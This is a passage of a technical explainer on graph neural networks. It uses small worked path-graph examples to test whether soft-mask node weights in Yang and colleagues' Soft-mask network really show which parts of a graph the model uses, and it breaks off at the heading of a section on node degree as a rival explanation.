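# Node weights in graph neural networks as evidence of which parts of a graph the model uses

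## Graph neural networks and the weights they put on nodes

A graph neural network is a machine-learning model that takes a graph as input. A graph is a set of nodes, such as the users in an online discussion or the atoms in a molecule, and a set of edges that link pairs of nodes. Each layer of the network updates a vector for each node, using the node's own vector and those of its neighbours, and the network computes its prediction from the resulting vectors. Some of these networks also learn a *node weight*, a number for each node at each layer that scales how much the node contributes. Researchers draw the weights as colours on the graph and treat the picture as showing what the model did. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2021) did this with graphs of Reddit discussions in *Soft-mask*. The first layer of their network put almost no weight on the densely connected middle of each graph, and they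 concluded that the node vectors "skip the root part". This conclusion assumes that a model ignores a node when it gives the node a weight near zero.

That depends on what the number multiplies, and on what else happens to the node on the way to the output.

### From node features to a prediction

Take four nodes in a row, a–b–c–d, and give each a single number as its feature: 1, 2, 3 and 4. (Real features are vectors, for instance the word counts of a document. For graphs whose nodes carry no attributes, Yang and colleagues encoded each node's number of neighbours instead.) In one round of neighbour aggregation, or *message passing*, every node collects its neighbours' vectors, combines them in a way that does not depend on their order, and merges the result with its own vector. Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, showed that at least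 eight earlier models fit this scheme. In general form, layer k computes

$$h_v^{(k)} = \mathrm{Update}\Big(h_v^{(k-1)},\ \mathrm{Aggregate}\big(\{\{h_u^{(k-1)} : u \in N(v)\}\}\big)\Big)$$

where $h_v^{(k)}$ is the *node state* of v after layer k, $h_v^{(0)}$ is its feature vector and $N(v)$ is the set of its neighbours. The double braces mark a collection in which values may repeat. Trained networks build the two functions from learned matrices and non-linear steps, but plain addition is enough to show how information moves:

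| | a | b | c | d | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| After layer 1 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 7 | 25 |
| After layer 2 | 9 | 18 | 22 | 16 | 65 |

Node b goes from 2 to 2 + 1 + 3 = 6. In the second layer, node a adds that 6 to its own 3. The 6 includes the feature of c, which is two steps from a. The feature of d doesn't reach a until the third layer.

If the task is to label the whole graph, a *readout* combines all node states into one vector, $h_G = \mathrm{Readout}(\{\{h_v^{(K)}\}\})$ for a network with K layers, and a classifier turns that vector into a label. A sum readout gives 65 for the path graph. Yang and colleagues tested a variant that sums the states of each layer separately and concatenates the sums, here (25, 65), so that early states also contribute directly to the output.

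The final state of a is 9, which expands to (1 + 2) + (2 + 1 + 3). This sum includes the features of a and b twice each and the feature of c once. The *computation tree* records this expansion. *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks* (Shin, Li and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a tree with the *target node*, the node whose output is being examined, at the top. Each node's children are the node itself and its neighbours, with one level per layer, and information flows upward. The same graph node can appear many times in the tree.

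Yang and colleagues use "root" and "leaf" in a different sense. They think of a graph as several parts joined together. A *leaf node* has connections only inside its own part, while a *root node* has connections to other parts or belongs to more than one. If we split the path into {a, b} and {c, d}, b and c are root nodes, and a and d are leaf nodes. If we split it into {a, b, c} and {d} instead, b becomes a leaf node and d becomes a root node. So the labels depend on how we divide the graph, and a graph usually has several root nodes.

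Whether a node is a leaf or a root in the graph does not determine its position in the computation tree. When the target is a, which is a leaf node, it is at the top of the tree, and the root nodes b and c are both among the entries at the bottom. This matters for any claim that a model works "from the leaves to the root". Information moves that way through the computation tree in every message-passing network, whatever the weights are, so the claim would be a finding only if it referred to the leaves and root of the graph.

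### Five kinds of weight

A *soft mask* is a number between 0 and 1 for one node at one layer, meant to approximate keeping the node (1) or dropping it (0). In the soft-mask network of Yang and colleagues, a separate mask generator computes the masks from the current node states. The layer multiplies each node's state by its mask as it aggregates the states, so the masks are part of the computation that produces the prediction. The masks in a graph don't have to sum to a fixed total, so they can all be near 1 or all near 0. Each layer computes new masks, so a node with a low mask in the first layer may have a high one in the third.

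An older method related to the soft mask acts only at the readout. Gilmer and colleagues describe a 2016 network that multiplies each final node state by a learned gate between 0 and 1 before summing them. If the gate for c in the path graph is 0, c's final state is removed and the sum falls from 65 to 43. But message passing has already added c's feature to the states of a, b and d, so it still accounts for 15 of the 43.

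*Node attention* in the narrower sense also requires the weights of all nodes in the graph to sum to 1. Knyazev, Taylor and Amer (2019), in *Understanding Attention and Generalization in Graph Neural Networks*, compute such weights with a small subnetwork and multiply each node's vector by its weight, so here too the model uses them. Because the weights must sum to 1, a relevant node can have a small weight. One of the paper's test tasks is to count the green nodes in a graph, and the ideal weight for each green node is 1 divided by the number of green nodes. With ten green nodes, each gets 0.1, although it is entirely relevant. In a Reddit graph of 430 nodes, about the average size in one of the collections that Yang and colleagues used, the mean weight would be 0.0023, and a colour scale from 0 to 1 would show the graph as nearly blank.

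Layers that use *top-k scores* go further and delete nodes. Gao and Ji (2019), in *Graph U-Nets*, project each node's vector onto a learned direction, keep the k nodes with the highest scores and remove the others together with their edges. The layer then multiplies each remaining vector by its own score, squashed to between 0 and 1. Without that multiplication, training could not adjust the direction, because choosing k nodes is all-or-nothing and yields no gradient. Deletion can disconnect a graph. If the layer keeps only b and d from the path, for example, no edge joins them. Gao and Ji therefore link remaining nodes that were up to two steps apart before the deletion. They also run an ordinary aggregation layer before each deletion, so the remaining vectors already contain some information from the neighbours that are removed.

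Deleting a node also differs from setting its vector to zero, as Knyazev and colleagues point out. A deleted node can no longer affect its neighbours, but a zeroed node does if the next layer adds a constant (a bias) to every node, because its vector becomes non-zero again.

Some methods called "hierarchical" group nodes rather than rank them. *Hierarchical Graph Representation Learning with Differentiable Pooling* (Ying, Morris and colleagues, 2018) describes a model that merges nodes into clusters, then treats the clusters as the nodes of a smaller graph. The model learns how much of each node to assign to each cluster, and each node's shares sum to 1. A share near zero means that the node belongs almost entirely to other clusters, not that it counts for less.

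*Edge attention* puts the number on a connection. In the networks of Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues (2017), in *Graph Attention Networks*, a learned function gives a score $e_{ij}$ to each neighbour j of a receiving node i. The layer turns the scores into shares and adds up the neighbours' vectors accordingly:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(e_{ij})}{\sum_{k \in N(i)} \exp(e_{ik})}, \qquad h_i' = \sigma\Big(\sum_{j \in N(i)} \alpha_{ij} W h_j\Big)$$

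Here W is a learned matrix, σ is a non-linear function, and $N(i)$ includes i itself. The network uses the shares to compute its prediction, but a node has a separate share for each neighbour that receives from it. In the path, c might supply 0.5 of b's input and 0.1 of d's, so no single number expresses how much c counts. The network also cannot give a neighbour a share of exactly zero, because an exponential is never zero. Yang and colleagues cite this limitation in favour of their masks.

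Veličković and colleagues suggested that analysing the learned weights might help with interpretability. But *How Attentive are Graph Attention Networks?* (2021) showed that the standard version ranks neighbours in the same order for every receiving node, so it is less selective than it seems. Weights in one layer are also multiplied by weights in later layers before they affect the output. In a two-layer network that Shin and colleagues trained, one edge has a weight of 0.9 in the first layer and 0.25 in the second. Its first-layer contribution is multiplied by a further 0.25 before it reaches the output. Adding its second-layer contribution gives 0.25 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.475, whereas averaging the two layers' weights, which had been the usual practice, gives 0.575.

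Finally, some methods produce masks that the model itself never uses. *GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019) starts from a trained network and holds its parameters fixed. For each prediction, it fits a mask over the edges so that the masked graph still yields the predicted class with high probability, while a penalty keeps the mask small. PGExplainer trains a separate predictor to decide which edges to mask, as *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing* (2026) describes. The network makes its predictions without these masks, which come from a second procedure, even though they look just like soft masks in a picture. Such a mask is a hypothesis about the network, and the fitting can go wrong even when the network is simple.

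Some graph neural networks have a built-in explainer. In the networks that Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues (2025) study in *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*, one module scores edges or nodes and extracts a subgraph, and a second module classifies the graph from that subgraph alone, so the scores affect the prediction. However, *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (2026) reports that such a model often produces different scores when rerun on the subgraph it extracted as its explanation, and that the scores change mainly on unimportant edges.

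### What it takes for an explanation to be right

A weight can be part of a computation and still explain it poorly. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), a paper about language models, separates two standards that people often confuse. An explanation is *faithful* if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output, and *plausible* if it convinces people. Suppose a network only counts nodes, and so returns 4 for the path graph. A picture that highlights b and c, the nodes whose removal would disconnect the graph, is plausible but unfaithful, because the network counts every node equally. A faithful picture would colour all four nodes alike, even though it would look uninformative.

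Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that judging whether an explanation makes sense measures its plausibility, not its faithfulness. They treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs checking, and a heat-map as a set of claims about which parts of the input matter more than others. Node weights drawn as colours are a heat-map. One can test these claims by erasing the parts with high values, which should change the output, or the parts with low values, which should not. Since any explanation simpler than the model will fail somewhere, Jacovi and Goldberg prefer to ask how faithful a method is, and on which inputs, rather than whether it is faithful.

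Two further terms make the erasure tests precise. A part of the graph is *sufficient* for a prediction if the prediction survives changes to everything else, and *necessary* if changing the part changes the prediction. Azzolin and colleagues use two rules that show how far these can come apart. Apply them to the path, and let the only permitted change be the removal of edges:

- Under the rule "the graph has at least one edge", the edge a–b is sufficient, because the rule holds whatever happens to the other two edges. It is not necessary, because b–c and c–d would still satisfy the rule without it.
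- Under the rule "no node is isolated", a–b is necessary, because a has no other edge. It is not sufficient, because removing c–d would isolate d.

For a trained network these become matters of degree. Let $\Delta$ be 1 if a random change alters the predicted label and 0 if it does not. For an explanation R, Azzolin and colleagues define

$$\mathrm{Suf}(R) = e^{-\mathbb{E}[\Delta]}, \qquad \mathrm{Nec}(R) = 1 - e^{-\mathbb{E}[\Delta]}$$

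where the changes fall outside R in the first formula and inside R in the second. They take the harmonic mean of the two as the degree of faithfulness, which makes faithfulness a narrower notion than it is for Jacovi and Goldberg. It is also a demanding one: under the first rule, the single edge a–b has a necessity of zero and hence a faithfulness of zero, although it is a perfectly good reason for the prediction.

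*Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) likewise requires a good explanation to be both sufficient and necessary, but *Measuring What Matters* (2026) still finds no consensus on what a good graph explanation is. *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* (2026) points out that a subgraph cut out for a test may be unlike any graph in the training data. If the prediction then changes, the missing nodes may have mattered, or the network may be responding to an unusual graph.

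## How a soft-mask layer selects part of a graph

A node whose state is the zero vector adds nothing to a sum. The soft-mask network of Yang and colleagues relies on this. If its layers set the state of every unwanted node to zero and combine nodes only by summing their states, the result should be the same as if those nodes had been removed from the graph beforehand. Soft masks are a trainable approximation of this removal.

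### The layer step by step

For a node v, layer k computes

$$h_v^{(k)} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(W^{(k)}\, m_v^{(k)} \Big[\, h_v^{(k-1)} \,\Big\|\, \sum_{u \in N(v)} m_u^{(k)}\, h_u^{(k-1)} \Big]\Big)$$

where $m_v^{(k)}$ is the soft mask of v in that layer, ‖ joins two vectors end to end, and ReLU is a function that replaces negative entries with zero. The steps are:

1. Multiply each neighbour's state by that neighbour's mask, and add up the results.
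2. Append this sum to v's own previous state.
3. Multiply the longer vector by v's mask and by the learned matrix $W^{(k)}$.
4. Apply ReLU.

Because v's mask is outside the brackets, it scales both v's own previous state and the messages from its neighbours. Each neighbour's message is also scaled by that neighbour's mask, so it is multiplied by $m_v m_u$, while v's previous state is multiplied by $m_v$ alone. If every mask is 0.5, v keeps half of its own state but takes only a quarter of each neighbour's. Lowering all masks equally therefore weakens the layer and also reduces the neighbours' influence relative to the node's own state.

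ReLU has the property that ReLU(mx) = m·ReLU(x) for any m that is not negative. The mask can therefore move outside the function:

$$h_v^{(k)} = m_v^{(k)}\, \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(W^{(k)} \Big[\, h_v^{(k-1)} \,\Big\|\, \sum_{u \in N(v)} m_u^{(k)}\, h_u^{(k-1)} \Big]\Big)$$

In this form, the mask multiplies v's finished state, which after k layers summarises everything within k steps of v. Yang and colleagues therefore describe the mask as the weight of the k-step substructure around v. A strongly coloured node in a picture of layer 3 represents everything within three steps of it, and the neighbourhoods of nearby nodes overlap.

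The factors also multiply across layers. In the path a–b–c–d, let W add the two halves of the joined vector, so that the layer does the plain addition used earlier. The feature of c reaches a through b after two layers, multiplied by $m_c^{(1)} m_b^{(1)} m_b^{(2)} m_a^{(2)}$. If all four masks are 0.5, a sixteenth of the feature reaches a, and if any of them is zero, none of it does.

One number thus governs what a node receives, what it sends and what it keeps. Finkelshtein, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperative Graph Neural Networks*, separate the first two. In their networks each node takes one of four actions in every layer:

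| | Receives from neighbours | Sends to neighbours | Keeps its own state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | yes | yes | yes |
| Listen | yes | no | yes |
| Broadcast | no | yes | yes |
| Isolate | no | no | yes |
| Soft mask of 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Soft mask of 0 | no | no | no |

In this scheme, an isolated node still updates itself from its own previous state, whereas a mask of 0 erases that state too. No mask value lets a node receive messages without also sending them.

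### An exact match with the chosen subgraph

Yang and colleagues prove two results about what the masks can do. Let S be any set of nodes in a graph G, and let $G_S$ be the subgraph made of those nodes and all edges of G between them. The masks act on nodes, so they cannot remove an edge while keeping both of its ends. For a node v in S, let $t_v^{(k)}$ be the state that v would have if the same layers ran without masks on $G_S$ alone.

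- **Lemma 3.1.** There are masks for which $h_v^{(K)} = t_v^{(K)}$ for every node v in S, where K is the last layer.
- **Theorem 3.2.** There are masks for which the sum readout of the whole graph equals the sum readout of the subgraph: $h_G = t_{G_S}$.

The simplest masks that satisfy both are 1 for every node in S and 0 for every other node, at every layer. (Yang and colleagues use a different assignment in their proof, with fewer zeros.) To check the equality by hand, take the path with features 1, 2, 3 and 4 and keep a, b and c:

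| | a | b | c | d | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masks, both layers | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | |
| Full path, layer 1 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 0 | 14 |
| Full path, layer 2 | 9 | 14 | 11 | 0 | 34 |
| a–b–c alone, layer 1 | 3 | 6 | 5 | | 14 |
| a–b–c alone, layer 2 | 9 | 14 | 11 | | 34 |

In the first layer, c computes 3 + 2 + 0 × 4 = 5, as it would if d did not exist. Without masks the readout was 65; now it is 34 for either graph.

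The general case follows by induction on the layers. Suppose the states inside S match those of the subgraph $G_S$ after layer k − 1. In layer k, each node in S sums its neighbours' states. Neighbours outside S contribute zero, so this equals the sum over its neighbours in $G_S$, and the new states match too. Nodes outside S have a mask of 0 and end the layer at ReLU(0) = 0, so they add nothing to the readout.

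This proof needs every operation to be *zero invariant*, meaning that adding zero vectors to the input doesn't change the result. That requirement explains several design choices, as we can see by changing them one at a time.

The layer has no bias, because a bias would make a zeroed node non-zero again. If each layer of the example added 1, node d would end each layer with the state 1, because its mask multiplies the incoming vector but not the constant. The readout would be 45 for the full path and 44 for a–b–c alone. This difference grows with the number of dropped nodes. In a Reddit graph with 400 dropped nodes, the readout would contain 400 copies of the constant.

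The activation function must also return 0 for an input of 0, as ReLU does. A sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, returns 0.5 for an input of 0, so every entry of a dropped node's vector would become 0.5.

Averaging fails because it includes the zeros in the number of values it divides by. If c averaged its neighbours in the first layer, it would get 2 from b in the short path, but (2 + 0)/2 = 1 in the full one. An average in the readout would give 34/3 ≈ 11.3 for the subgraph and 34/4 = 8.5 for the masked graph. A sum also has an advantage unrelated to masks. *How Powerful Are Graph Neural Networks?* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2018) showed that an average preserves only the proportions of different neighbours, and a maximum preserves only which kinds are present. A sum can preserve the full collection, including how often each kind occurs.

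Both results assume that someone has already picked S and set the masks to zeros and ones accordingly. The equality then follows, so the layer can work on any chosen part of a graph as if the rest were absent. Neither result shows that a trained network will produce such masks, or that the part it picks will be the one that matters for the task.

### Leaf nodes first, root nodes later

If the masks stay the same in all layers, the network works on a single subgraph. Yang and colleagues wanted the masks to differ between layers. In a graph made of several parts, this could let the network encode the leaf nodes of each part first and bring in the root nodes later.

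To see how this could work, extend the path with a fifth node e, whose feature is 5. Let the parts be {a, b, c} and {c, d, e}. Node c belongs to both parts and is the root node, and the other four are leaf nodes. Three layers are enough:

| | a | b | c | d | e | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 15 |
| Masks, layer 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | |
| States, layer 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 24 |
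| Masks, layer 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | |
| States, layer 2 | 6 | 6 | 12 | 18 | 18 | 60 |
| Masks, layer 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | |
| States, layer 3 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 12 |

In layer 1 the zero at c separates the two sides, so b holds 1 + 2 = 3 and d holds 4 + 5 = 9. In layer 2 the root node adds these two summaries to get 3 + 9 = 12. Layer 3 keeps only the root node for the readout. Without the masks, c's feature would have entered b and d in layer 1, making their states 6 and 12, and the summaries would no longer describe the two sides separately. The processing is hierarchical because the network encodes the pieces separately and then combines the results.

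In a picture of such a sequence, a node that reappears in a later layer may have lost its own feature. In the example, the root node's state after layer 1 is zero and its neighbours received nothing from it, so the 3 is gone. If the 3 were replaced with 300 and the masks stayed the same, no later number in the table would change. The root node returns in layer 2 only as a position where messages from both sides meet. Yang and colleagues similarly note that, in their protein graphs, a weight of 0 in the first layer means that the final representation doesn't include that node's attributes.

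In the middle layer, the leaves and the root both have a mask of 1. As weight moves from the leaves to the root, both masks must be above zero in the same layer at least once, because a leaf's message to the root carries the factor $m_{\text{root}} m_{\text{leaf}}$. If layer 2 instead had a mask of 0 for the leaves and 1 for the root, node c would compute 0 + 0 × 3 + 0 × 9 = 0, the leaves would also be zero, and the last-layer readout would be the same for every graph.

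### Why top-k pooling cannot follow this sequence

Top-k pooling deletes nodes, so a node such as c stays removed once a layer removes it, and each layer's node set is a subset of the previous layer's. Top-k pooling therefore cannot produce the sequence above, which starts with the four leaves and then adds the root.

Deletion and masking also lose different information. Gao and Ji aggregate before each deletion, so b and d would already contain part of c's feature when c is deleted, but c's position in the graph would be lost. A mask of 0 in the first layer keeps c's position but removes its feature. In its review of pooling methods, *LGRPool* (2025) criticizes deletion because the discarded nodes' information is lost at every pooling step, but a first-layer mask of 0 removes a node's feature even more completely.

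Deleted nodes can return when the task requires a label for each node, because Gao and Ji then add "unpooling" layers to the second half of their network. These layers restore the original graph with a zero vector at each deleted node, and the next aggregation layer computes new states for those nodes from their neighbours, much as happens to c in layer 2 of the table. Skip connections also carry states from the first half of the network directly to the second, so it can recover content that a zero mask would have destroyed. But nodes are restored only after all the deletions are finished, and the unpooling layers don't choose which ones to bring back.

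Yang and colleagues' second objection to top-k pooling is that the user must fix in advance how much of each graph to keep. Soft masks don't require this. *Towards Sparse Hierarchical Graph Classifiers* (2018) sets a ratio k and keeps ⌈kN⌉ of a graph's N nodes. At k = 0.5, three pooling layers reduce a 430-node discussion graph to 215, 108 and 54 nodes, and an 18-node molecule to 9, 5 and 3, regardless of how much of either graph the task requires.

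Other methods also avoid the quota. Knyazev and colleagues had already replaced it with a threshold on the attention weight. Their weights sum to 1, so a threshold of 0.01 lets through at most 99 nodes, but the number varies from graph to graph below that cap. Yoon and Jang (2026), in *Graph-Dependent Pooling*, use no preset threshold. Their method adds up the attention that each node receives from all the others. The average of these totals is always 1, and the nodes above it become the centres of clusters. All nodes then share out their content among the centres, so nothing is simply discarded. Soft masks are therefore no longer the only methods that let the size of the selected part vary, but they still differ from the deletion methods because a node can have a low weight in one layer and a high one in the next.

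### The mask generator

The masks in these examples came from us. In the soft-mask network they come from the mask generator, a small graph neural network with its own parameters. In outline it has the form

$$m_v^{(k)} = \mathrm{sigmoid}\Big(\mathrm{MLP}^{(k)}\Big(\mathrm{Aggregate}\big(h_v^{(k-1)},\ \{\{h_u^{(k-1)} : u \in N(v)\}\}\big)\Big)\Big)$$

where the MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a stack of ordinary fully connected layers that ends in a single number. Training adjusts the generator together with the rest of the network, using only the error of the final prediction. No one tells the network which nodes should have high masks.

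The generator has biases, although the main layer must not. Its output only multiplies node states, so its biases cannot make a zero state nonzero. They also let training set the mask value anywhere between 0 and 1 for a node whose own state and neighbours' states are all zero. Without biases, that value would always be sigmoid(0) = 0.5.

The sigmoid never gives exactly 0 or 1 for a finite input. An input of −4.6 gives about 0.01, and an input of 4.6 gives about 0.99. The equalities in Lemma 3.1 and Theorem 3.2 therefore hold only approximately for masks that the generator can produce. Yang and colleagues answer that the layer is continuous, so as a mask approaches 0, the layer's output approaches what it would be at 0. In the four-node path, a mask of 0.01 for d instead of 0 changes the readout from 34 to about 34.13. Continuity guarantees a close approximation if the mask is small enough,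 but 0.01 may not be small enough, because the error also depends on the size of the states that the mask multiplies.

A soft-mask layer uses a sigmoid to approximate a choice between 0 and 1 because a hard choice, like the selection of k nodes in top-k pooling, provides no gradient for training. Finkelshtein and colleagues instead have their network randomly sample a definite action for each node, so that isolated nodes are fully isolated, and use a smooth approximation only to compute gradients. The drawback is that two runs on the same graph can differ.

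The generator also limits which subgraphs the network can select. It applies the same function to every node, so two nodes whose surroundings look alike at every depth must get the same mask. As Xu and colleagues describe, a node's vector captures its computation tree, and identical trees give identical vectors. If the nodes of the four-node path have no attributes, their features are just their numbers of neighbours: 1, 2, 2 and 1. The end nodes a and d then always have equal masks, so the generator cannot select {a, b, c}, although the lemma allows it. In a discussion graph with the same kind of features, all users whose only link is to the same central user share one mask. Random actions, as in the networks of Finkelshtein and colleagues, can make such nodes differ.

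The generator takes input from all nodes, including those it then gives a mask near zero. A node can therefore affect its neighbours' masks even when its own message is blocked.

### Many channels and all layers

Yang and colleagues also tested a version in which each node has a separate mask for every entry, or *channel*, of its vector. The last layer of the generator then outputs d numbers instead of one, where d is the length of the node state, and the layer becomes

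$$h_v^{(k)} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(m_v^{(k)} \odot W^{(k)} \Big[\, h_v^{(k-1)} \,\Big\|\, \sum_{u \in N(v)} m_u^{(k)} \odot h_u^{(k-1)} \Big]\Big)$$

with ⊙ for multiplication entry by entry. If all entries of a mask are equal, this is the original layer again. Otherwise, the place of the mask relative to W starts to matter. The sender's mask acts on the channels of the old state, before W mixes them, and the receiver's mask acts on the channels of the new state, after the mixing. Channel 5 need not represent the same thing on both sides.

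In the multi-channel version, a node has a separate weight for each channel, so it can pass on one kind of information but not another. It therefore has no single weight to draw as a colour. Yang and colleagues tried 64 to 256 channels on social networks, and a picture would have to reduce that many weights per node to one, for example by averaging them. Their published Reddit pictures come from the version with one mask per node. The multi-channel network failed to converge on the Reddit collections, which they attribute to the large number of nodes, so they replaced its sum readout with an average. Theorem 3.2 does not cover that variant, because dropped nodes still count in the average's denominator.

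The readout has two forms as well. In the plain form, a node with a final mask of 0 makes no direct contribution. The variant that joins the sums of all layers computes

$$h_G = \Big\|_{k=1}^{K} \sum_{v} h_v^{(k)}$$

For the five-node example, the joined readout is (24, 60, 12). The leaves have a mask of 0 in layer 3 but still contribute to the first two entries, so with this readout the last layer's masks alone don't determine which nodes reach the output. With the simple assignment of zeros and ones, the joined readout also equals the subgraph's, because the states match at every layer.

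That equality depends on starting the count at k = 1, as Yang and colleagues do. Xu and colleagues, whose network joins its layers in the same way, start at k = 0, with the raw features. No mask has acted on those features yet, so a term for k = 0 would pass every node's feature to the classifier. In the four-node path with d masked out, that term would add 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10, whereas the subgraph alone gives 6.

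### Comparison with edge attention

Veličković and colleagues convert attention scores into shares to make them comparable across nodes, and no share is ever exactly zero. Yang and colleagues object to this, but their objection, taken literally, also applies to their own sigmoid masks. A neighbour whose score is 10 below that of the only other candidate gets a share of about 0.000045, which is also the sigmoid of −10.

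The main difference between masks and shares is that masks are independent of one another, so all the masks in a neighbourhood can be near zero at once. Shares must sum to 1, so when one neighbour's share falls, another's must rise. Adding the same constant to every score in a neighbourhood leaves the shares unchanged. *Capacity-Controlled Global Attention for Graph Transformers* (Liu, Yiu and colleagues, 2026) analyses this constraint in graph transformers, networks in which every node can draw on every other node and not only on its neighbours. Each node's output is always a weighted average of the incoming vectors, so the node must take something in even when none of them is relevant. Rescaling the scores before the normalisation doesn't help, since the shares still sum to 1. Liu and colleagues instead multiply the finished average by a sigmoid gate. After 16 layers, the gated network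 retained 73% of the initial diversity among its node vectors, compared with 51% without the gate.

A graph attention network includes each node in its own neighbourhood, so it could ignore a node's neighbours by giving the node itself nearly all of the attention. Mustafa and Burkholz (2024), in *GATE*, tested whether trained networks learn to do this. In one experiment they generated random graphs of 1,000 nodes and gave each node a feature that encoded its label, so that the neighbours were of no use. The attention networks kept mixing in the neighbours anyway. Mustafa and Burkholz attribute this to training, because ignoring the neighbours requires large attention parameters, and the way gradients balance between layers keeps those parameters from growing freely. For neighbouring nodes i and j, a change that lowers j's share of the attention in i's neighbourhood also tends to raise i's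 share in j's. When they gave the network separate attention parameters for a node itself and for its neighbours, it could ignore the neighbours.

The soft-mask layer can exclude a node's neighbours more simply, without using the masks. It concatenates the node's own state with the neighbour sum, so different columns of W multiply the two parts. Setting the columns for the neighbour sum to zero stops all aggregation in that layer even if every mask is 1, so a picture of the masks would not show it.

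A weighted average also cannot count a node's neighbours, as Finkelshtein and colleagues note. If the neighbours have identical features, three of them give the same average as thirty, while a masked sum can distinguish the two cases.

Edge attention can weight c differently for b and for d. The soft-mask layer has a single mask for c, and the factor on each connection is the product of the two nodes' masks, so c can matter to b and be irrelevant to d only if d's own mask is low. Yang and colleagues consider this appropriate for predictions about whole graphs, where they want each node's overall importance. It is a restriction for tasks in which a node's relevance depends on the recipient.

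The two mechanisms can also work together. In *Gating and Learnable Temperature for Graph Attention Mechanisms*, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026) keep the shares of edge attention and add a gate between 0 and 1 for each node and channel, computed from the node's own state. In one variant, the gate multiplies what a node sends and also affects the attention scores. In another, it multiplies the node's new state after aggregation. The multi-channel soft mask does both multiplications with the same set of numbers.

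## The layer-by-layer pictures and the argument built on them

A trained soft-mask network computes one mask per node in each layer for every graph it processes. Yang and colleagues drew these masks layer by layer for ten graphs, using deeper colours for higher weights. Four of the graphs were Reddit discussions, and two each came from COLLAB (scientific collaborations), NCI1 (chemical compounds) and PROTEINS.

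### Reddit graphs

In the Reddit graphs, each node is a user, and an edge means that one user replied to another's comment. In the first of the four layers pictured, nearly all the weight is on the leaf parts, and the root part in the middle of the drawing has almost none. The root part's weight rises in later layers. By layer 4, some nodes have weights of about zero, so they add almost nothing to a readout that sums only the last layer's states.

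The differences between nodes also shrink from layer to layer. Yang and colleagues attribute this to overlap, since a weight in a late layer applies to a large neighbourhood and large neighbourhoods share most of their nodes. The overlap can be complete. If one user is linked to 100 others who have no other links, every node is within two steps of every other, so from layer 2 onwards each node's state covers the whole graph. A dark node and a pale node in layer 4 would then both summarise the whole discussion.

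The meaning of "root part" is less clear. Yang and colleagues define root nodes by their links between parts, but they identify the root part of a Reddit graph by its position in the middle of the drawing. They describe the graphs as tree-like, with most nodes in the root, where dense connections form an overlapping clique (a group in which every node is linked to every other). The edge counts don't fit a large clique. Errica, Podda and colleagues (2019), in *A Fair Comparison of Graph Neural Networks for Graph Classification*, give averages of 430 nodes and 498 edges for the collection REDDIT-BINARY. A tree with 430 nodes has 429 edges, and a clique of 30 nodes would need 435. COLLAB graphs are dense, though. They average about 74 nodes and 2,458 edges, and 74 nodes can have at most 2,701 edges.

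The middle of a Reddit drawing is therefore probably crowded because the layout places linked nodes near each other. In their GNNExplainer paper, Ying and colleagues observed that question-and-answer threads have two or three highly connected users, each linked to many users with few links, while other discussions look more like trees. The average user has only about 2.3 links, so if most nodes are in the root part, many of them must have few links. The pale area in layer 1 could be the best-connected users (the hubs), the users around them, or both.

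### COLLAB, NCI1 and PROTEINS

In the COLLAB pictures, nodes with many neighbours have relatively low weights. Yang and colleagues point out that the state of such a node can grow quickly and dominate the representation of the whole graph. They interpret the low weights as limiting that growth, not as a sign of hierarchy.

NCI1 graphs are small, with about 30 atoms on average, and most nodes stay active in every layer, though with different weights. Yang and colleagues conclude that the relevant structure in such molecules extends over the entire graph. The PROTEINS graphs have node attributes, and their weights depend on both the attributes and the links. Yang and colleagues suggest that zeros in the first layer could help researchers find which attributes matter for the task.

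So the move from leaves to root is a finding about Reddit. More generally, Yang and colleagues report that the weights change between layers on most of the collections they tested, and that a part of a graph with low weights in an early layer can have high weights later.

Yang and colleagues sampled the graphs at random, which protects against hand-picked examples, but four graphs is a small sample of the almost 19,000 in the three Reddit collections. They report no summary statistic, such as the average first-layer weight of nodes with a given number of neighbours. They trained many networks per collection, using ten-fold cross-validation repeated ten times, but do not say which network produced the pictures or whether others gave similar ones. Their published code comes with instructions for rerunning the accuracy tests but none for reproducing the pictures.

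Graphviz laid out the graphs, using its sfdp program for the large Reddit and COLLAB graphs and neato for the small molecules and proteins. A different program would move the nodes without changing their weights, which matters when a node's position determines whether it counts as part of the root.

### From the pictures to a claim about the model

Yang and colleagues write that the rising weight of the root part "can be the evidence that the hierarchical structures are captured". In their abstract, they say less cautiously that the masks give insight into the structures the model has learned.

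The inference has some support. Yang and colleagues had argued on theoretical grounds that a network should encode the leaf nodes first and include the root nodes later, and the Reddit weights follow that order. Nothing in the training procedure required the mask generator to produce this order, and top-k pooling could not have produced it.

Yang and colleagues do not spell out the steps between the colours and the conclusion. The inference seems to need four premises:

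1. **A weight near zero means that the network does not use the node in that layer.** Without this, a pale root part in layer 1 would not show that the network encodes the leaf parts separately.
2. **A large weight means that the node has a large influence on the output.** Otherwise the darker root part in later layers might contribute little to the prediction.
3. **One computation has one weight pattern.** If a network could compute the same result with the weights in a different order, the order in the picture would say little about how the network works.
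4. **Training puts weight where the task requires it.** This connects the network to the data. It is needed for the claim that Reddit threads have a hierarchy that matters for telling them apart.

The next four sections test these premises in turn. Even if all four are true, the conclusion could be wrong. The network might really leave out the middle of the graph in layer 1 because the task requires it, but the reason could be that the nodes there have many neighbours rather than that they connect the parts of a hierarchy.

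### The number of neighbours as a rival explanation

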